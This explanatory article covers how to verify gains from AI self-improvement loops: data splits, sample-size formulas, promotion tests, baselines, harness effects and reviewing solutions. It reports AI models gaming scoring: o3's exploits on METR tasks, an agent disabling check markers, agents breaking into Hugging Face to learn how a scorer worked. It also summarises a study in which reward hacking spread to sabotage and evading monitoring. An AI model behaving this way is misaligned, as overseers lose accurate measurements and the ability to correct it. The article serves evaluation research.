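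For questions with checkable answers, researchers could also count how often each model is right. Suppose the tuned version wins 60% of votes against the old one, but both are right 70% of the time. Researchers could then show voters the correct answers and have them vote again. If voters still prefer the tuned version, it is probably better for them. If its share of the vote falls to 50%, tuning only made its answers more persuasive.

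A training loop should probably keep the two scores separate. If it combines them, a solver can make up for wrong answers with attractive ones, and the total won't show that this has happened.

### How often solvers exploit the scoring

Even a well-meant scoring rule can reward the wrong behaviour. In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for agents that uses signals from their work as well as votes. One signal, Steerability, originally measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. An agent that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that made none earned nothing. A loop that trained on this signal could have taught its agents to make mistakes that were easy to fix. Arena changed the rule in September.

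Solvers do exploit such flaws. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent disabled the markers of a check, and setters in SepaRank committed to false answers. It also happens in ordinary tests. In June 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function there.

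It seems unlikely that o3 misunderstood the task. When METR asked it ten times whether this behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time. The rates apply to one model from 2025. They include only the cases that METR detected, so the true rates could be higher.

An overall average would hide how much exploiting the scoring can affect a ranking. Suppose two solvers can each legitimately solve 50 of 100 tasks. If one also exploits the scoring on 30% of the tasks it would otherwise fail, it scores 65, and a loop that keeps the top scorer will choose it. At a rate of 0.7%, its expected score is only 50.35, and ordinary noise would affect the ranking far more than the exploits.

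Solvers can score higher on many benchmarks without getting better at solving the tasks. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight well-known agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and the web-browsing test WebArena. Their automated auditor found ways to exploit all eight and could get near-perfect scores on most of them without solving the tasks. The audit shows what a solver could do if it looked for flaws, but doesn't estimate how often solvers cheat. Because these flaws exist, anyone interpreting a high score on these tests needs to check how the solver got it.

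OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### When training rewards the exploit

Training can turn an occasional exploit into a habit. When one attempt exploits a flaw in the verifier and the others in its group try to solve the problem and fail, group-relative training rewards the exploit as strongly as it would reward the only correct answer. If the same flaw affects many problems, the solver soon learns to look for it.

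In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether this habit spreads to other behaviour. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to exploit coding tests, either through extra training documents or through its instructions. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because those exploits would work on them.

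The model learned to exploit the tests, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on evaluations of whether it would cooperate with people who had harmful aims, interfere with monitoring, or hide its real goals, although no one had trained it to do these things. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their study, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The detection tools it produced were 65% as effective as those from a comparison model.

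After standard safety training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An improvement loop that checks the model only with chat questions would therefore miss the problem.

Three other measures worked better. The first was to stop the model from exploiting the tests, for instance by penalising exploits. The second was to make the safety training more varied. The third, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, was to change the instructions during training so that they explicitly allowed the exploits. This reduced the other misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still exploited the tests more than 99% of the time.

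The researchers propose that a model that exploits a test against its instructions also learns to see itself as something that breaks rules, and that it is less likely to carry that lesson over to other tasks if the instructions allow the exploit. But permission doesn't make the scores more accurate. A loop that used inoculation prompting alone would still select the solver best at passing tests without doing the work, so the tests would need fixing as well.

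The researchers told the model about the exploits in advance and chose tasks where they would work, so the study shows what can happen once a solver learns to cheat, but not how often solvers learn to cheat unprompted in ordinary training. The misbehaviour was fairly easy to detect, and the researchers didn't consider these models dangerous. They worry more about future models that might find subtler exploits and hide the resulting behaviour better.

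## Checking that an improvement is real

Suppose a team reports that its loop has raised a solver's score from 68.5% to 71.5%. Luck, leaked problems or a flaw in the scoring could each produce that gain even if the solver is no better. No single test rules out all three, so the team needs several, most of which it must plan before the search starts. An outsider judging the claim can ask for the same evidence.

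### Split the problems first

The team first divides the problems into three sets. The loop can use the first set without limit, including the logs of failed attempts. It uses the second set to choose which variants to keep. The third set stays unused until the search is over, when the team runs the original and final solvers on it once.

*Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits its tasks into three sets to test agents that rewrite their own instructions. Each agent studies 80 tasks and keeps an edit if the agent's score on another 20 doesn't fall. The final score comes from 40 other tasks that aren't used in making or choosing the edits.

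The third set isn't really new if it contains near-copies of problems in the first, such as the same problem with different numbers. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), which tests self-improving agents on text-based games, generates its final problems first and then rejects any study problem that duplicates one of them. For coding, it is probably safest to put all tasks from one project in the same set.

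Splitting the problems into three sets exposes overfitting and solvers that won by luck, but not problems that affect all three sets equally, such as leaked answers or a scoring flaw shared by every problem. It also uses up problems, which is a serious drawback when a benchmark has only a few hundred.

### How many problems the last set needs

The number depends on whether the two solvers attempt separate sets of problems or share one set. For separate sets, the earlier formula for telling two solvers apart still works, with 1.96² in place of 4 to match the usual 95% threshold. For a 3-point gap between solvers near 70%, it gives

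$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.03}\right)^2 (0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3) \approx 1{,}800$$

problems each. Fewer are enough if the solvers share problems, because only their disagreements count. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for this case. If the solvers disagree on a share *d* of *n* pass-or-fail problems and differ by Δ overall, it comes to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

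With disagreement on 15% of the problems, the number needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.03}\right)^2 (0.15 - 0.03^2) \approx 640$$

These numbers are minimums. With 640 shared problems, a solver that really is 3 points better will reach the threshold only about half the time, since its measured lead is as likely to come out below 3 points as above. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, replace 1.96 with 2.80:

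| True gap | Separate sets, minimum | Shared set, minimum | Separate sets, 80% chance | Shared set, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16,000 | 5,800 | 33,000 | 12,000 |
| 2 points | 4,000 | 1,400 | 8,200 | 2,900 |
| 3 points | 1,800 | 640 | 3,700 | 1,300 |
| 5 points | 640 | 230 | 1,300 | 460 |

A test needs more problems when some of them are related. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the simple one, so the same precision would take about nine times as many questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Reaching the precision they report would take roughly three to six times as many problems.

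A team that can't get more problems can have each solver attempt each one it has several times. In Miller's example, with difficulties spread evenly from impossible to trivial, four attempts per problem halve the variance of a score. More attempts can reduce it by at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from which problems are in the set.

### Limit how often the loop sees the scores

Every score returned to the loop reveals something about the selection problems, which is why the Ladder hides small improvements. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule called REUSE. Under this rule, the loop receives no selection scores, only which candidate replaced the current solver or that none did. It can still use a separate development set freely.

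A candidate has to pass a paired sign test. If it and the current solver disagree on *M* problems and the candidate wins *w* of them, the test calculates how likely that many wins would be with a fair coin:

$$P(\text{Binomial}(M, \tfrac{1}{2}) \geq w)$$

This probability must be below an allowance that shrinks as the search goes on. In round *t*, after *p* promotions, with *K* candidates per round and a total error budget α, each comparison receives

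$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

Here $\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p}$ is the number of possible promotion histories by then, and the extra *K* accounts for the choice among the current candidates. The allowances add up to no more than α. With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the search is a real improvement.

Part of each allowance goes to estimating the size of the gain. If half of each allowance goes to the test and there are eight candidates per round, a candidate that loses no disagreements needs at least 11 wins in the first round. It needs at least 30 in the tenth round if there have been two promotions by then.

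Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on a loop in which a small Qwen model tuned a program for predicting types of forest cover. Each method ran 30 times for 200 rounds, with 2,000 selection examples. Another 50,000 examples, which no method could see, showed which promotions were real:

| Rule for promotion | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest measured gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
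| Ordinary 5% test on each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| 5% budget, divided evenly | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

The lenient rule in the first row produced as much real improvement as REUSE. Nearly a fifth of its promotions were worthless or harmful, but the good ones made up for them. So the strict test mainly helps a team that needs to know which edits work, for example to use them elsewhere.

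It also needs a lot of problems. By the paper's formula, on 500 problems with 15% disagreement, an edit would have to gain about 7 points in the first round and 11 in the tenth after two promotions. Most coding benchmarks are too small for that. A plan that needs fewer problems is to fix the number of selection rounds in advance, accept some false promotions, and rely on the third set for the final result. The team can use that set only once, because if it dislikes the result and resumes the search, the third set has become another selection set and the team needs a new one for the final result.

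### Record every variant

The lead a winner needs to count as a real improvement depends on how many variants competed, so the log should include every variant, even those that failed, crashed or were tried by hand. It should also record how the tests were run. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, recommends fixing the evaluator's model, version, prompt, tools and retry rules, and keeping traces and costs. If the evaluator reran crashed attempts for the new solver but not for the old one, the new solver could score higher because of the retries alone.

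Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for public claims. The trail would cover how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the organisers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. It would include both scores if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest. He wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for instance, reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks.

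Keeping such a log requires little beyond storage. It makes hidden selection visible, but even a complete log can't correct the wrong scores a flawed test produces.

### Repeat the whole search

An unchanged solver can get quite different scores on the same problems. In *Trace Evolution Bench*, DeepSeek v4 Pro attempted the same 40 coding tasks four times with no edits, under each of three random seeds:

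| Seed | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 67.5% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| 43 | 62.5% | 65.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| 44 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |

The scores under seed 44 would have looked like a 10-point improvement if they had come in reverse order. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the unchanged agent's gain from the evolved agent's, and count the difference as an improvement only if it exceeds the range of the unchanged agent's scores. Seven of the nine DeepSeek results met this standard.

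That control is noisy too, though. The unchanged agent happened to get worse in all three runs, by 6.7 points on average. The evolved agents gained only 4.4 points on average, so most of their 11.1-point advantage came from the control's chance decline. Averaging many more runs of the unchanged agent would give a fairer baseline.

Retesting the final solver shows how noisy its score is, but only repeating the search shows whether the method reliably finds improvements. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), three such methods raised an agent's held-out score on office-type tasks from 38.0% to between 41.3% and 42.0%. The standard deviations over three runs were 1.2 to 3.1 points, so the order of the three methods is weak evidence of which is best.

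Three runs are a bare minimum. A 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way with three runs, and about 0.7 with ten. Repeating the search is the most expensive check in the procedure. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 per search, ten runs would cost $220,000. If every run uses the same problems, repetition also can't show whether all the runs overfitted to those problems.

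### Give a plain baseline the same budget

A search that makes hundreds of attempts will often find something good even if its clever parts do nothing. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this with two simple methods in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. One samples many programs independently from a language model and keeps the best. The other shows the model earlier programs that ran, chosen at random regardless of score.

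With a budget of $20 per problem, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary search, on four of nine maths problems, and the second did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the comparison is rough, but there is little evidence here that its extra complexity helped.

Gideoni and colleagues also compared searches for programs that make a small model better at AIME competition problems. The winning programs scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 problems used for testing than on the 2024 problems used for selection. When the model instead answered each question five or ten times and the most common answer was used, the score dropped by only about 5 points and was higher on the test than that of any winning program. The searches had mostly picked programs that scored well by chance in a noisy evaluation. When the researchers retested the most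 promising candidates more often before choosing, even the plain search found a program about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

A fair comparison of search methods has to give each one the same amount of compute. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 logged runs and found that comparing methods by number of attempts gave evolution about six times the budget of independent sampling. Once they matched the tokens and removed programs that exploited the scorer, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one task, it still led by 23% to 28%.

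Evolution may still be worth using on some problems. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs for managing mobile networks, evolution kept improving over 64 attempts, while plain prompting gained little after the first few. The study ran each setting ten times, so the difference is less likely to be luck. But it gave both methods the same number of attempts, not the same number of tokens, so some of evolution's advantage may come from longer prompts.

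The baseline should also get the same instructions as the final solver. ShinkaEvolve reached the best known result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt, but in only one of three without them. If the final solver uses more compute per problem than the original, the original should get the same amount. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beneath the Surface* that most gains in reliability also made an agent more expensive to run.

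Adding a plain sampling baseline roughly doubles the resources an experiment needs. The baseline shows whether the search caused a gain, but not whether the gain is real, because plain sampling can also overfit and exploit flaws.

### Use new problems and another model

The third set came from the same source as the other two, so it may share their leaks and quirks. There are three main ways to get fresh problems:

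| Source | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New competitions | Human results help to adjust for difficulty | Few problems, and some resemble old ones |
| Private test set | Every solver gets the same problems | It can leak, and outsiders can't inspect it |
| Time-limited contest | The solver is final before the test data exist | The wait can take months |

A gap between public and private scores is hard to interpret because overfitting is only one possible cause. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* (2024), from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, reports that the program that won the 2020 contest scored 39% on public puzzles and 17% on a new semi-private set. GPT-4o, with hardly any tuning, also fell from 9% to 5%, while a newer program built on GPT-4o went from 42% to 43%. ARC Prize listed small samples, contamination, overfitting and unequal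 difficulty as possible causes. A team can avoid much of this confusion by also running its original solver on the private problems, since harder problems should lower the scores of both the original and the improved solver.

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) propose treating a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over a network. By that rule, a private set is no longer safe once it has been used to test a model on another company's servers. They prefer contests such as the Konwinski Prize, in which entrants submit coding agents, and the organisers freeze them for three months and then test them on bug reports collected during that time.

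Most of these researchers work at Kaggle, which hosts such contests, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They do openly discuss contests that went wrong, including one to find alien signals in telescope data, where the files' timestamps gave away the answers. They also accept that a one-time test is hard to reproduce. A team can run a similar test without a contest by freezing its original and final solvers, waiting for new problems to appear, and running both solvers on them.

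If the loop changed the program around a model, the team should also test that program with another model. The DeepSeek gains in *Trace Evolution Bench* mostly disappeared with GLM and MiniMax, where only 3 of 15 comparable results passed. A gain that disappears with a second model can still be real, but the edits may suit only the first model, as seemed to happen with the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot agent. Testing on a different benchmark similarly shows how widely the gain applies, though an improvement limited to Python bugs is still an improvement.

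### Keep the set-up the same

Changing the program that connects a model to a test, often called a scaffold or harness, can affect a score more than switching to a new model. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. An open model's score also depends on which company serves it, because some companies cut answers short or return errors that count as failures.

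The gap was even larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model under two harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

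ARC Prize uses the first harness to compare models on equal terms and the second to measure what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Both uses are reasonable, but a score from one harness can't be fairly compared with a score from the other. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

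A comparison of the solver before and after an improvement loop should vary only what the loop changed. If the loop trained the model, both versions should run in the same harness. If it rewrote the harness, the model, provider and settings should stay fixed. This requires one more run of the old solver. The harness used to compare two models may still happen to suit one of them better, so a second harness is worth trying when the gain is small.

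### Read some of the solutions

Finally, someone should look at what the solver did, starting with the problems where the original and final solvers got different results. These include problems that only the original solved. All sixteen evolved agents in *Beneath the Surface* gained some tasks but lost others they had previously covered.

If a share *f* of the solutions exploit the scoring, the chance of seeing at least one in a random sample of *m* is

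$$1 - (1-f)^m$$

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit, a reviewer needs to read 59 randomly chosen solutions if 5% are exploits, and 299 if 1% are. At the 0.7% rate METR found for o3 on its broader set of tasks, the reviewer needs to read about 430. Reading only solutions to newly solved problems should find exploits faster, because a new exploit would raise the score on those problems.

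The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench. A developer then found that the test environment contained the projects' complete history, including later changes, and that the model had read the solutions there. Reading a few transcripts could have revealed this, whereas testing the model on more of the same tasks would have confirmed the high score.

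Reading also finds honest solutions that pass the tests but aren't good enough to use. METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 patches by AI agents, most of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers didn't know who had written them. They also reviewed human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of those. After allowing for this strictness, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

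Human developers usually revise their work, but the agents had no chance to, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. The study also shows that review takes skilled people's time and that their decisions vary. A reviewer may also miss an exploit that looks like ordinary code.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Test that would confirm it |
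|---|---|---|
| The score rises on the selection set but hardly at all on the final set | Overfitting | Run the original and final solvers on many new problems of the same kind |
| Progress comes in many tiny steps | The loop is keeping lucky variants | Retest the unchanged solver several times and compare the steps with its spread |
| Only one search found the gain | Luck | Repeat the search with new seeds |
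| The report covers only the winning variant | Hidden selection | Get the full log and retest the winner on fresh problems |
| The search wins per attempt but uses longer prompts | Extra compute | Give plain sampling the same number of tokens |
| The solver does much better on old problems than on new ones | Contamination | Ask the model to reproduce the reference answers, and compare old and new problems of equal difficulty |
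| The solver passes tests that require unstated details | Memorised solutions | Remove those tests and score it again |
| The score jumps suddenly, or solutions become strangely short | Reward hacking | Read the newly solved problems, fix the flaw and rerun both solvers |
| A judge's scores rise while checkable accuracy stays flat | The judge has become lenient, or answers are only more persuasive | Test the judge on its anchor, and have people compare answers without knowing which solver wrote them |
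| The old and new scores come from different harnesses | A change in set-up | Run both solvers in both harnesses |
| The gain disappears with another base model | Edits that fix one model's habits | Run the original and final programs with several models |
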